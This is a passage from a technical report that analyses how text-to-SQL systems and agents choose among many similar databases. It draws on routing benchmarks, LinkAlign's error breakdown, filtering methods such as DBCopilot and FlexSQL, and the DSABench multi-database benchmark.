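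Nobody appears to have run the opposite test, adding irrelevant tables while keeping the prompt the same length. The closest evidence is Luoma and Kumar's statistical analysis of 183,825 generated queries. Apart from whether the needed columns were present, the total number of columns in the prompt mattered most, and the share that was irrelevant had little additional effect. If the analysis used natural logarithms, each doubling of the number of columns was associated with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of a correct answer. However, more columns also meant more tokens, and larger schemas came with different questions, so the correlation has at least two possible causes.

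How the model accesses the schema seems to matter more than either. Liu and colleagues also tested Apex-SQL, an agentic system that explores a database step by step, on databases with more than 5,000 columns. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it answered 43.7% of the questions correctly with an average of 48,300 tokens. With the raw schema pasted in, the same model had answered 9.4% correctly on the middle group and none on the largest. The gap can't be attributed entirely to access, because the sets of questions differ and Apex-SQL does more than fetch schemas selectively. Compressing the schemas raised Apex-SQL's score by only 1.9 points, which suggests that its exploration had already dealt with most of the excess length.

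An agent that fetches schemas on request still has to decide which database to open. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell even though the added file names were probably far too little text to overload a current model. For such an agent, 50 databases on obviously unrelated topics may lower accuracy less than one that looks like the target.

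## Why are similar databases harder to rule out than unrelated ones?

Similar databases are harder to rule out because most of what identifies the target also fits them. A question that mentions aircraft is enough to exclude a hospital database, but to choose among five flight databases, a system may have to find the only one that records distances. The best evidence comes from experiments on database routing, in which a system chooses a database but never writes SQL, so a bad join or filter can't cause an error. These experiments help explain why the agents Tu and colleagues tested lost more accuracy when the added databases had names similar to the target's.

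### Routing as a ranking task

The task comes from *DBRouting* by Mandal, Patidar and colleagues (2025). Given a question q and a set of databases with schemas S₁, S₂ and so on, the system computes a score f(q, Sⱼ) for how well each database could answer the question, then ranks the databases by score. Only the database for which annotators wrote the question counts as correct, so part of the measured error comes from ambiguous questions that another database could also answer.

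The cheapest way to compute the score uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the question's vector q and the database's vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. The system can compute the database vectors in advance, so even a large catalogue adds little work per question.

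Mandal and colleagues pooled 140 Spider databases and tested 1,041 questions. An off-the-shelf embedding model ranked the target database first for 44.1% of the questions, and further training on routing examples raised that to 55.0%. Llama 3 70B selected the target for 59.8% when choosing from an embedding-based shortlist of ten.

In *Routing End User Queries to Enterprise Databases*, Sudarshan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) built larger test sets from 206 Spider databases (Spider-Route) and 80 BIRD databases (BIRD-Route). They used a stronger embedding model to shortlist five databases, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash re-rank them. The re-ranker has an advantage because it processes the question and the schemas together, but doing this with 206 schemas for every question would take a lot of computation. The table gives recall@1 for both methods and for a more elaborate re-ranking method they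 propose. The last row gives the share of questions whose target database made the shortlist, which is the highest recall@1 any re-ranker could reach.

| Method | Spider-Route | BIRD-Route |
|---|---|---|
| embedding similarity | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| re-ranking by Gemini | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| proposed re-ranking method | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| target on the shortlist | 87.0% | 82.7% |

The paper's results table appears to have the two datasets' headings swapped. As labeled, BIRD-Route has a recall@3 of 83.4% but a recall@5 of 82.7%, which is impossible because the top five include the top three. The assignment of results to datasets above agrees with the paper's text. The two columns are so similar that swapping them would not change any important conclusion.

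Even when the target was among the five shortlisted schemas, Gemini put it first only about 82% of the time on both datasets.

### Most wrong choices are about the right subject

Sudarshan and colleagues grouped databases with nearby vectors into clusters of similar size to see which ones the embedding ranking confused. This gave 10 clusters of 20 to 23 databases for Spider-Route and 5 clusters of 15 to 17 for BIRD-Route. When the ranking put a wrong database first, that database came from the target's cluster 86.2% of the time on Spider-Route and 75.0% on BIRD-Route, compared with about 10% and 19% for random wrong choices. For example, on questions about books, the ranking typically confused `book_2`, `book_press` and `book_review`.

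Together with the recall figures, this implies that the first-choice database was in the right cluster for about 95% of Spider-Route questions and 90% of BIRD-Route questions, but was the right one for only a little over 60% of the questions in each set.

The cluster percentages are probably inflated, though, because the same embedding model produced both the clusters and the ranking. Databases with nearby vectors tend to end up in the same cluster, and they also get similar scores for any question. Errors would therefore concentrate within clusters to some extent even if the clusters had little to do with subject.

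Mandal and colleagues grouped their 140 databases by hand, which provides a useful check. Their recall figures imply that 56% of the embedding model's wrong first choices, and 52% of Llama 3's, were in the same group as the correct database. Both figures are well below 86%, but they are roughly ten times what chance would give, since only about one pair of databases in twenty shares a group. The manual grouping may understate the effect because 21 databases are each alone in their group, so any error on a question about one of them counts as a confusion between subjects.

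So similarity clearly matters, but the 86.2% shouldn't be taken as its size.

Similarity between databases also complicates the effect of catalogue size. Mandal and colleagues report that recall@1 for the off-the-shelf embedding model fell from 87.7% with 20 databases to 51.1% with 160. Every method tested in *LinkAlign* (2025) also lost recall as the number of databases in its AmbiDB dataset grew. But the original 20 databases in Mandal and colleagues' test seem to be an unusually easy set. When they drew seven other sets of 20 from the remaining 140 databases, recall@1 averaged 63.1%, lower than the 65.8% they report for a set of 60.

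Those seven sets were matched to the easy one in the number and size of their groups, so by that measure all the sets contained equally many similar databases. But the databases within the easy set's groups are only loosely related. One group contains databases about voters, countries, cars, tennis and poker players, which are easy to tell apart. The questions also differ between the sets, so similarity may not explain the whole 25-point gap. Still, the number of databases is a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows how similar they are.

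When a system searches for tables instead of databases, its errors are also mostly within the right database. In *Schema-First Retrieval*, Agrawal and Indukuri (2026) examined 377 cases in which a table the question needed was missing from the top five. In 59% of them, plausible tables from the same database ranked above the needed one. The top five contained no table from the right database in only 6% of cases, typically because the question was as generic as "how many users". This is weaker evidence about similar databases, since the tables most similar to the needed one are usually in the same database.

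### How one decisive column gets lost

Mandal and colleagues read 100 of the errors made by the embedding model, Llama 3 or both, and attributed 34 to confusion between databases on the same subject. For the question "What is the name and distance for aircraft with id 12?", the target is `flight_1`, but the systems chose `aircraft` or `flight_company`. All three databases have aircraft names and IDs, but only `flight_1` has distances. In such errors, the target was usually among the top three.

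An embedding model has trouble using such a clue because it compresses the schema into a vector without the question, so it can't give `distance` extra weight when distance matters. It can also rank a database that repeats one relevant word above a database that covers the whole question. For a question about the number of departments in each school, the embedding model ranked `department_management` above the correct `college_1`, apparently because the first mentions departments more often. Another 25 of the 100 errors were partial matches like this. Llama 3, which processes the question and schema together, didn't make this kind of error.

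Many names overlap when databases are pooled. *RASL* (2025) gives the example of a Spider question about districts whose shops sell certain numbers of products. In the pooled collection, 19 tables contain the word "products", 8 contain "store" and 6 contain "shop". The right table is `shop` in `employee_hire_evaluation`, a database whose name suggests a different subject. A short list of candidates can easily miss this table, although *RASL* found that a longer list solved the problem.

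Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured the effect by making altered copies of tables from Spider and BIRD databases. The copies keep much the same structure and subject but no longer contain the answer. For a question about late deliveries in one quarter, for example, a copy might cover other quarters instead. Their benchmark, TCR-Bench, has 209 questions and 637 tables. The best embedding model ranked a table from the right group of similar tables first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. So when it found the right group, it picked the right table about 27% of the time. Picking at random from the group would do about as well, at 22% or 30% depending on whether one counts copies that lack a needed column.

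The vectors show why. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Across the whole collection, the average distance between two tables was between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on the model, but within a typical group of look-alikes it was only 0.08 to 0.11. That limits how far any question can separate two tables. If all vectors have length 1, the difference between the scores of the target t and a look-alike s is

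q · t − q · s = q · (t − s) ≤ |t − s| = √(2 · distance(t, s)).

The scores of two tables can differ by up to 1 when the tables are 0.5 apart, but by at most 0.45 when they are 0.1 apart. The actual difference is usually much smaller, because most of what distinguishes the tables is unrelated to the question.

Artificial copies are an extreme case, but Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in 217 real tables from a company. One embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 94.8% of questions, but ranked the right table first for only 14.3%. On TCR-Bench, re-ranking raised the share of correct first choices from 18.2% to 57.4%. The re-ranker and the embedding model were the same size and started from the same base model, so the improvement seems to come from processing the question and the table together rather than from using a bigger model.

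Matching questions to parts of a schema rather than the whole might also help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. With the same small embedding model and 80 BIRD databases, Mandal and colleagues report a recall@1 of 86.3%, while Sudarshan and colleagues report 43.7% in their text. Sudarshan and colleagues take their low score as a sign that their benchmark is harder, but the two groups also used the model differently. Sudarshan and colleagues computed one vector for each complete schema, although the model takes only 512 tokens and many BIRD schemas are longer. Mandal and colleagues scored each database by the three tables that best matched the question, which preserves more detail.

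Mandal and colleagues also attached BIRD's hints to each database's tables, including the hints written for the test questions, so searching for the hint closest to a question could identify the target database. On a smaller set of 11 databases, removing the hints lowered recall@1 from 97.7% to 91.0%. These figures don't show how much of the gap between 86.3% and 43.7% comes from finer matching and how much from the hints.

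### Scoring the match phrase by phrase

The method that Sudarshan and colleagues propose makes the system account for every part of the question. It re-ranks the same five shortlisted databases in five steps:

1. A language model lists which tables in each database can be joined. It does this once per database, before any question arrives.
2. For each question and each candidate database, the model picks out the meaningful phrases and maps each one to the columns it could refer to. A phrase that fits no column gets the mark N/A.
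3. The system computes a coverage score, e^(−nx), where x is the share of phrases without a column and n is a number of at least 1 that sets how severe the penalty is.
4. It sets connectivity to 1 if the mapped columns are in tables that can be joined, directly or through other tables, and to 0 if they are not. When a phrase has several possible columns, one workable combination is enough.
5. It multiplies coverage by connectivity and ranks the databases by the result. If two databases tie, the one whose columns are closer in meaning to the phrases, by average cosine similarity, ranks higher.

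The fourth step uses an ordinary graph search, so the language model only has to supply the list of joins and the mapping.

One example in the paper is the question "Find the attribute data type for the attribute named 'Green'". The target is `product_catalog`, where Green is the name of an attribute. When Gemini re-ranked the databases directly, it put `products_gen_characteristics` first, apparently because that database has a colour column and green is a colour. Suppose the model extracts the three phrases "attribute data type", "attribute named" and "Green", and n = 5. The phrases and n are illustrative, since the paper gives neither.

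| Database | Unmapped share x | Coverage e^(−5x) | Connectivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `product_catalog` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `products_gen_characteristics` | 1/3 | 0.189 | 1 | 0.189 |
| `phone_1` | any | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour column still matches "Green", but one of the other phrases has no match in the schema, which lowers the database's score by about four-fifths. These totals match the reported scores of 1.0, 0.188875 and 0. Other values of n would also give these scores if the unmapped share were different. The zero for `phone_1` must come from connectivity, because e^(−nx) is never zero.

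In another example, "What is the transmitter of the radio with the largest ERP_kW?", the result depends on whether the tables can be joined. Three rival databases have columns that fit the phrases, but in tables that can't be joined, so they score 0 and the target wins with 0.8265. With n = 5, that score would mean that one phrase in about 26 had no column, which is puzzling because the question has only 11 words. No other value of n fits both examples well either, so the formula Sudarshan and colleagues ran may differ slightly from the printed one.

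The method beat direct re-ranking by 8.4 points on Spider-Route and 10.7 on BIRD-Route. When the target was on the shortlist, the method ranked it first 92% of the time on Spider-Route and 95% on BIRD-Route. Some of the gain over direct re-ranking may have little to do with coverage or joins. The method runs the mapping step separately for each of the five candidates, while the direct prompt covers all five at once and tells Gemini to output only the ranking, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. Sudarshan and colleagues don't test the steps one at a time, and a current reasoning model might do much better with the direct prompt.

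Gemini 2.5, given a shortlist of 20 databases, reached a recall@1 of 92% for Spider-Route and 89% for BIRD-Route on 500 questions that the original set-up had got wrong. Because the sample contains only failures, this test can't show whether the longer shortlist, which includes more similar databases, would cause errors on questions that the original set-up had got right.

The scoring can separate databases that share a subject but differ in their schemas, like the three with aircraft, but not databases with the same schema. On the library question, "loans", "North district" and "2024" map to the same columns in `town_library` and `college_library`, and the tables can be joined in both. If the model also extracts "town", the phrase lowers both scores equally because neither database has a column for it. The tie-break also ties because it compares the same phrases with the same column names.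 A plain re-ranker that sees the database names would have a better chance here.

A tie-break may be arbitrary even when it selects a single database. For "How many books are there?", `book_2`, `book_press` and `book_review` all score 1. The method correctly ranks `book_2` first because its column names are closest to the word "book", although nothing in the question favours that database.

### What an agent can check

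Both routing studies rank databases by their schemas, plus some descriptions for BIRD. An agent can also run queries and look at the stored values, which are sometimes enough to identify the right database. *RASL* quotes a BIRD question, "Where is Amy Firth's hometown?" Many databases have columns for people's names and cities, so their schemas do little to narrow the choice. An agent can search for Amy Firth and rule out every database that doesn't contain her name. For questions like this, routing experiments overstate how much trouble a similar database should cause an agent.

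Stored values don't always distinguish similar databases, since `college_library` also has rows that match the library question. A re-ranker is given five schemas together, but an agent may stop at the first database that gives a sensible result and never compare it with the others.

*TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether looking at contents helps, again using TCR-Bench. Its agent searches the tables for words and values, inspects the matching rows and revises its search. If the table it picks can't answer the question, it tries the next one. With up to ten steps, the agent tried the right table at some point for 50.7% of questions. A re-ranker's first choice was right for 42.1%, and an embedding model's for 17.2%.

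That comparison favours the agent, which gets several attempts. The last table it tried, which it used for its answer, was right for 43.1% of questions, almost the same as for the re-ranker. However, the agent was worse at finding the right subject and better at telling similar tables apart. The reported scores imply that its last table came from the right group for only about 57% of questions, against 78% for the re-ranker's first choice. When the group was right, the agent picked the correct table 75% of the time and the re-ranker 54%.

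Re-rankers can read contents too. Those on TCR-Bench receive the tables' contents, and the larger one in the earlier study, choosing among ten candidates, matched the agent's 75% within the right group and found that group more often. But the contents of a whole database rarely fit in a re-ranker's input, so an agent has to decide which values to look up. It will do so only if it suspects that the first plausible database might be the wrong one.

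## At which step does an irrelevant schema cause the error, and does filtering help?

An irrelevant schema can cause an error both when the system chooses a database and when it writes the query. Tests on pooled databases suggest that accuracy drops at both steps, especially when the databases are similar. Filtering out irrelevant databases before the model writes the SQL can help a lot, but if the filter keeps the wrong database instead of the right one, it removes everything the query needs.

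### Two chances multiplied together

For a system that picks a database and then writes SQL for it, accuracy is roughly

A ≈ r · c,

where r is the chance of settling on the right database and c is the chance of correct SQL given that choice. The formula is only approximate because a query on the wrong database occasionally returns the right result by luck.

The agent in the earlier example answers 62 of 100 questions with the target database alone and 57 with five distractors. With the target alone, r is 1, so c is 0.62. If the distractors affect only the choice of database, r has fallen to 0.92, because 0.92 × 0.62 ≈ 0.57. If the agent still finds the right database every time, c has fallen to 0.57, perhaps because irrelevant schemas in its context lead it to write worse queries. A perfect router would recover the whole loss in the first case and none of it in the second. We can't tell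 which case applies from the two accuracies alone, which is why the lack of traces in Tu and colleagues' experiment matters.

Multiplying values of r and c measured in separate experiments is also risky. Suppose half the questions are clearly worded, with r = 1 and c = 0.8, and half are vague, with r = 0.8 and c = 0.4. The system answers 56% correctly, but multiplying the averages, 0.9 × 0.6, gives 54%. The value of c has to come from the questions for which the system found the right database.

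An agent that can backtrack needs a different formula for r. Let p be the chance that it opens the right database first, and d the chance that, after a wrong first choice, it notices and ends up in the right one. If it never leaves the right database by mistake, then

r = p + (1 − p) · d.

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.8. If the distractors are like `river_gauges`, where the query fails with an error, d might be 0.9, which makes r 0.98. If they are like `college_library`, where the same query returns a believable number, d might be 0.1, which makes r 0.82. With c at 0.62, the agent would answer 61% of the questions in the first case and 51% in the second. Similar distractors could therefore do more harm than random ones even if the agent opens them first no more often.

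Backtracking also means that r and c no longer describe separate steps. The agent often learns that it is in the wrong database only by running a query, so its SQL affects its choice of database. Each wrong choice of database uses steps and leaves another irrelevant schema in the context, which may lower c.

### Where 500 questions went wrong

In *LinkAlign* (EMNLP 2025), Yihan Wang, Peiyu Liu and Xin Yang give the most detailed breakdown of such errors. They took 500 random Spider questions and let the system draw on the schemas of all the databases. These were too long for one prompt, so an embedding model retrieved the parts most similar to each question, and DIN-SQL, a single-pass method, wrote the query from those parts. Its execution accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 85.3% in the usual setting with one database.

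Wang, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by hand. In the last column below, their percentages are converted into shares of all 500 questions.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed part of the schema the query needed | 23.6% | 7.7% |
| The query used the schema of an unrelated database | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| The query omitted or misused a table | 19.8% | 6.5% |
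| The tables were right, but the query omitted or misused a column | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Errors other than schema linking | 31.7% | 10.3% |

In one example of a model using an unrelated schema, the question asked for "the first name of students who have both cats and dogs". The right column was `f_name` in the table `Student`, but the model used `first_name` in the table `People`, from another database. The wrong column has the more natural name. Retrieval had supplied both columns, and the system never chose a database.

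An agent should recover from this particular error fairly easily. When it runs the query on the students' database, it will get an error message because there is no table `People`. Retrieval misses may also be less serious for an agent. In *LinkAlign*'s example, the question is which semester both master's and bachelor's students enrolled in, and the retrieved schema lacks the table of degree programmes. An agent that had opened the right database could find the missing table by listing the tables.

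The first two rows of the table account for 12.0% of the questions. Of the other 88.0%, DIN-SQL answered about 77% correctly, well below 85.3%. The pooled schemas therefore also appear to have lowered SQL accuracy when the system had the right schema and stayed within the right database.

This is a rough estimate for two reasons. The 85.3% figure is also the score DIN-SQL's developers published for GPT-4 on Spider's hidden test set, so it may come from different questions and a different model. *LinkAlign* lists DIN-SQL with GPT-4 at 82.8% on Spider's development questions. The categories also overlap. In the example of a wrong table, a model takes a name from `people` instead of `student`. This seems very similar to the cats-and-dogs case, so some of the errors in the third row may also be confusions between databases.

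### The same methods with one database and with many

Spider's databases are mostly easy to tell apart, so Wang, Liu and Yang built a harder dataset, AmbiDB, from it. They created groups of "synonymous" databases, such as several about colleges, that share part of their schema. They then added tables and columns on the same subject to each database, taking care to keep the original queries valid.

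The original questions often revealed the target database, so a language model rewrote them to fit the parts that the databases share. It avoided words that match names in the databases but included subtle details from which a reader could infer the right database. A model then wrote SQL for each new question, checked the result against the question, and could adjust the wording once. The researchers reviewed the pairs by hand and discarded the longest 10% and shortest 5% of the questions, because long questions tend to reveal the database and short ones can make the right columns too easy to find. The review checked that the SQL was correct, but another database in the group might still be able to answer the question.

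*LinkAlign* reports how well six methods select tables and columns on AmbiDB, with the target database given and with many databases pooled. "Located" means neither of the first two errors in the earlier table occurred. "Exact" means none of the four schema-linking errors occurred. The last column divides the exact share by the located share.

| Method | One database: exact | Many: located | Many: exact | Many: exact if located |
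|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 44.2% | 59.7% | 13.3% | 22% |
| PET-SQL | 39.5% | 66.4% | 22.0% | 33% |
| MAC-SQL | 30.1% | 65.1% | 9.7% | 15% |
| MCS-SQL | 34.1% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 22% |
| RSL-SQL | 42.2% | 62.4% | 17.9% | 29% |
| LinkAlign, agent version | 51.5% | 67.6% | 22.4% | 33% |

On AmbiDB, the other databases still cause errors after the system has located the target. The last column is lower than the first for every method, by between 6 and 22 points, whereas the two would be about the same if the other databases interfered only with finding the target.

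For the five older methods, the likely reason is that similar tables from other databases are still in the prompt. That can't be the reason for LinkAlign, because it discards the other databases before it selects tables. LinkAlign may have worked from only the retrieved parts of the target database's schema, but the published results don't show whether it did.

The same calculation for Spider shows no consistent loss after locating the target, which would make sense if only similar databases cause that loss. But PET-SQL got more Spider questions exactly right with many databases (38.6%) than with one (33.4%). Extra databases should not help, so the two Spider tests probably differed in their questions or inputs. The AmbiDB comparison may have a similar problem, though its gaps are larger and all in the same direction.

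None of these figures measures execution accuracy. A query can be correct even if the system selected an extra column, so the exact share overstates how often the final answer would be wrong.

### How LinkAlign filters

LinkAlign tries to prevent these errors in three steps:

1. **Query rewriting.** The system retrieves parts of schemas that resemble the question. A language model looks at them, guesses what is missing and rewrites the question to resemble the missing part. The system then searches again and adds the new results to the old ones. For the question about master's and bachelor's students, the first rewrite mentions a table of degree programmes and the next one a table of enrolment records.
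2. **Response filtering.** The system groups the results by database. A language model ranks the databases by how well they fit the original question, and the system keeps only the best one.
3. **Schema parsing.** A language model selects the tables and columns for the query from the remaining database.

The pipeline version makes one model call per step, while in the agent version several copies of the model play different roles and debate. For filtering, a "data analyst" proposes a database and a "database expert" tests the choice by sketching a query for that database. These agents argue about schemas but don't explore databases through tools, so they are not text-to-SQL agents in this report's sense. Both versions used GLM-4-air, a model well behind current ones, to choose schemas.

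Wang, Liu and Yang tested what each step contributes by removing query rewriting, response filtering or both. The table shows the share of questions for which the system located the target.

| Steps included | Spider, pipeline | Spider, agent | AmbiDB, pipeline | AmbiDB, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 80.0% | 73.6% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| rewriting only | 81.9% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 58.5% |
| filtering only | 85.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
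| both | 85.4% | 86.4% | 69.4% | 67.6% |

The biggest effect is in the agent version on Spider, where removing the filter lowered the share from 86.4% to 66.7%, below the 73.6% with neither filtering nor rewriting. Rewriting alone did harm there because each new search adds results and never removes any. A new search is likely to bring in the missing table, along with tables from other databases that resemble the model's guess.

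The error rates show the same trade-off. *LinkAlign* reports that rewriting reduced retrieval misses by 6.9% in the pipeline version and 10.8% in the agent version, but increased the use of unrelated schemas by 5.7% and 8.4%, respectively. When a filter followed, rewriting helped in every case, although it gained only 0.1 points for the pipeline version on Spider.

Filtering raised the share of located targets in all eight comparisons in the table, but its effect on the later choice of tables and columns was less consistent. Without rewriting, adding the filter to the agent version lowered the exact share from 32.9% to 30.6% on Spider and from 17.6% to 15.1% on AmbiDB. In the full agent version on AmbiDB, the filter raised the exact share from 14.5% to 22.4% but lowered the average share of needed schema items found from 60.6% to 56.9%. This trade-off would be expected from a filter that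 keeps a single database, because it removes irrelevant items when it chooses correctly but discards everything useful when it chooses wrongly.

The quality of the filter therefore matters a great deal. On BIRD, the agent version located the target for 83.4% of questions, more than any other method. The pipeline version located it for only 66.8%, fewer than all five older methods, none of which has this filter. But the agent version is slower. Its three steps together took about 71 seconds per question on a sample from Spider 2.0-lite, compared with 14 for the pipeline version.

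*LinkAlign* doesn't report how much execution accuracy the full method recovers when databases are pooled. Its execution tests on Spider and BIRD use one database and skip the first two steps. On Spider 2.0-lite, the score rose from 1.46% to 33.09% when LinkAlign was added to DIN-SQL, but the model also changed from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-R1, and that benchmark specifies the database for each question. Filtering clearly improves the choice of database in these experiments, but its effect on final answers has to be inferred.

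### Keeping several tables or committing to one database

A less drastic filter keeps a short list of tables, which can come from different databases. *AttnLink* (2026), a method for schema linking within one database, keeps more tables than a query may need because, as in the pruning experiments, leaving out a needed table does more harm than including a few irrelevant ones. When databases are pooled, however, irrelevant tables can also do real harm, as the cats-and-dogs question shows.

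*FERN* (Rao and Gopinath, 2026) produces such a list without a large language model. The system searches a pool of 876 tables from 166 Spider databases and is not told which database is the target. Three existing search methods propose 100 tables, and a small model ranks them. It uses signals such as whether a name in the question occurs among a table's stored values and how strongly the rest of the database matches the question.

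The ranker learned only from BIRD's training questions. On Spider, it ranked every table the query needed in the top five for 95.6% of questions, compared with 83.9% for the search methods alone. It takes about 0.2 seconds per question. A system like this would probably have prevented many of the retrieval misses in the earlier error analysis.

Filtering the tables to a short list would not prevent the use of unrelated schemas. Spider's questions need only 1.5 tables on average, so most of the tables in a typical list of five are irrelevant, and some may belong to other databases. Rao and Gopinath measure only whether the right tables are on the list, not what a model does with the rest.

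They also tested 121 real questions from BEAVER, a benchmark built from organisations' data warehouses. The results show how much harder real warehouses can be. Even a list of fifteen tables included every table the query needed for only 49.6% of the questions. A single-pass system working from those lists could hardly answer more than half of the questions correctly, however good its SQL. An agent could exceed that limit by looking for the missing tables.

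DBCopilot, which Wang and colleagues first released in 2023, takes the opposite approach and is designed not to mix tables from different databases. A small router model receives only the question and generates the name of a database followed by the names of its tables. For "Which singers held concerts in 2022?", it should produce `concert_singer` and then `singer`, `singer_in_concert` and `concert`. A large language model then writes the SQL using those tables.

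The router uses a graph that links a starting point to every database, each database to its tables, and each table to the tables it can be joined with. It can only generate names by following these links, so once it has produced `concert_singer`, it cannot produce a table from another database. This would have prevented the cats-and-dogs error, but if the database name is wrong, every table name after it will be wrong too.

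The router has to learn the whole catalogue in training, because its input doesn't include the schemas. Wang and colleagues therefore sample sets of related tables and have a model invent questions for them. They tested the system on pooled databases from three standard text-to-SQL datasets and two designed to test robustness. The router improved recall by up to 19.88% and execution accuracy by 4.43% to 11.22% compared with other retrieval methods. Unlike the main LinkAlign results, these results include the effect on final answers, though with models from several years ago.

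Training the router on invented questions has a weakness when databases are similar. A model would invent nearly the same questions for `town_library` and `college_library`, but each set would be labeled with a different database, so the router would have no basis for choosing between them. DBCopilot can pass several candidate schemas to the SQL model, which keeps the correct schema available but means the SQL model could again confuse it with the others.

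### A filter in daily use

The Chinese search company Baidu uses a related design in a system that serves thousands of its employees every day. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which selects a view before it selects any columns. A view is a saved query that users can treat as a table. For the library, a view called `member_loans` could join each loan to the member who took it out. Answering the question about the North district would then need no further join.

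In CoeusBI, a language model writes such views in advance from the schemas and the company's documentation. For each question, the system retrieves a matching view by embedding similarity and removes the columns that the question doesn't need. A model then describes the query in an intermediate form, which an ordinary program converts into SQL. The system's "routing agent" doesn't choose a database; it distinguishes new questions from follow-ups.

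Selecting a view first works partly because it leaves fewer things to choose from. Four of Baidu's business lines have 20 to 52 views each. But the views average 92 to 219 columns, so column selection still matters.

Lian and colleagues tested the views with DIN-SQL and the model DeepSeek-R1-0528. On data from one Baidu business line, adding views raised execution accuracy from 6.03% to 23.49% and cut the share of queries with joins from 90.8% to 25.7%. On BIRD, accuracy rose only from 61.67% to 63.40%. These gains come from simpler queries as well as from any narrowing of the schema. The comparison is good evidence that joining tables in advance helps, but it provides little evidence about whether views help a model avoid look-alikes, because it did not add distractor databases.

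When CoeusBI can't interpret a question or convert its intermediate form into SQL, it passes the question to a human expert. The expert writes a query that answers the question and later helps to improve the views. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only when the system detects a problem. A view with the right columns but the wrong data would not cause either failure, so the question would not be passed to the expert.

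### Changing the choice late

All these filters act before the model writes the SQL, but *FlexSQL* lets an agent reconsider its choice of schema after seeing the results. The agent starts with only the names of the schemas in a database (in a large warehouse, these schemas are groups of related tables). It picks the schemas that look relevant and explores them. It then writes several plans that interpret the question differently and turns each plan into a program.

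After running a program, the agent reviews the output. If it finds a mistake in the code, it repairs the code, up to three times. If it finds that the plan used the wrong tables, it returns to planning and can explore the database again. A majority vote among the results decides the final answer.

An example in *FlexSQL* shows why looking at the data late can help. A question asks for patents in materials science from a database with 48 tables, but no table or column has that name. The agent lists the values of a column in the `TECH_CLASS` table and finds the subject there as codes from MS-01 to MS-09. Another system missed the table and returned all patents from the period, whatever their subject.

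FlexSQL's tests include the 135 SQLite tasks that Tu and colleagues used. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and one attempt per question, FlexSQL answered 57.8% of them correctly, compared with 48.1% and 45.2% for two other systems using the same model. Voting among eight attempts raised its score to 64.4%. But each question came with its database, so there were no distractor databases to recover from. The improvement also reflects FlexSQL's other features, such as its varied plans and its option to write Python.

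This kind of backtracking would probably work well with a random distractor, because the review checks for missing tables. With a similar distractor, such as `college_library`, the review might find nothing wrong with the plan or the result.

Voting might not help either. FlexSQL picks the relevant groups of tables before it writes its plans, so all the plans start from the same selection. If an agent chose its database this way, eight attempts in `college_library` could all return the same wrong answer. Voting could reveal the mistake only if the plans used different databases, and even then most of them might use the wrong one.

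## How do agents do when a question needs several databases from a large catalogue?

The best current agents find exactly the right databases for about 60% of such questions, and they complete far fewer. The main evidence is *DSABench*, a benchmark that Jinlong Luo, Haoran Wu and Bo Xu published in October 2026. Most of its questions need several databases, whereas the routing experiments described earlier have one target database per question. A selection is wrong if it misses even one database or includes an extra one.

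Each of the 815 tasks has a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases, 66 on average, and the agent needs one to eight of them. The databases come from Spider, BIRD and the newer LiveSQLBench, which contributes only 24 tasks. No task mixes databases from different datasets.

### Five types of task

| Type | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-target | 92 | find the one database that is needed |
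| Parallel | 305 | query several databases independently |
| Sequential | 22 | use the result from one database in a query on another |
| Exploratory | 291 | work out which databases cover an indirectly worded request |
| Interactive | 105 | resolve an ambiguity that decides which database is right |

The parallel, sequential and exploratory tasks make up the 618 that need several databases jointly.

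In one sequential task, the user wants to know what types of vocals are in a song that has the same title as a certain film. The film costs 0.99 to rent, and fewer than three copies are in stock. The catalogue has 22 databases. The agent has to find the film in `sakila_1`, a DVD rental database, and then look up its title in `music_2`. The film turns out to be *Badlands*, so the second query is:

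```sql
SELECT type
FROM vocals AS v
JOIN songs AS s ON v.songid = s.songid
WHERE s.title = 'Badlands';
```

The word "Badlands" appears nowhere in the question. An agent that picks both databases but queries them separately can't write the last line.

When a question needs two similar databases, finding one can keep an agent from finding the other. In one parallel task, the first half asks which hockey player had the most penalty minutes in the 2000–2001 season, and the answer is in `ice_hockey_draft`. The second half asks about players from 2003 to 2005 with 200 to 250 penalty minutes, and the answer is in `hockey`. Both databases record penalty minutes, so an agent may stop searching after it finds one of them.

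### Searching the catalogue

Agents explore the catalogue through a set of tools called RouteEnv. They can search for a phrase, read a summary of a database, inspect its tables and columns, and look up possible links between databases. RouteEnv replaces the databases' names with codes, so an agent can't recognise a famous sample database by name. Agents also can't see the reference SQL or which databases are correct.

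None of these tools runs a query. The agent submits its choice of databases together with a plan, and a separate step then writes the SQL for each database. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, Spider-Agent could open a database, get an error or an odd result, and try another. Agents in *DSABench* can't do this, so it measures how well they choose databases from descriptions but not how well they recover from a bad choice.

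The benchmark's own search engine shows why complete sets are hard to find. Luo, Wu and Xu checked how many of the needed databases were among its ten highest-ranked results:

| Databases needed | Average share of them in the top ten | Tasks with all of them in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2–3 | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| 4–5 | 79.8% | 40.8% |
| 6–8 | 61.5% | 3.9% |

The row for two or three databases includes the interactive tasks, with both possible databases counted as needed. Those databases are unusually hard to search for, which probably explains why the average share is slightly lower in this row than in the next.

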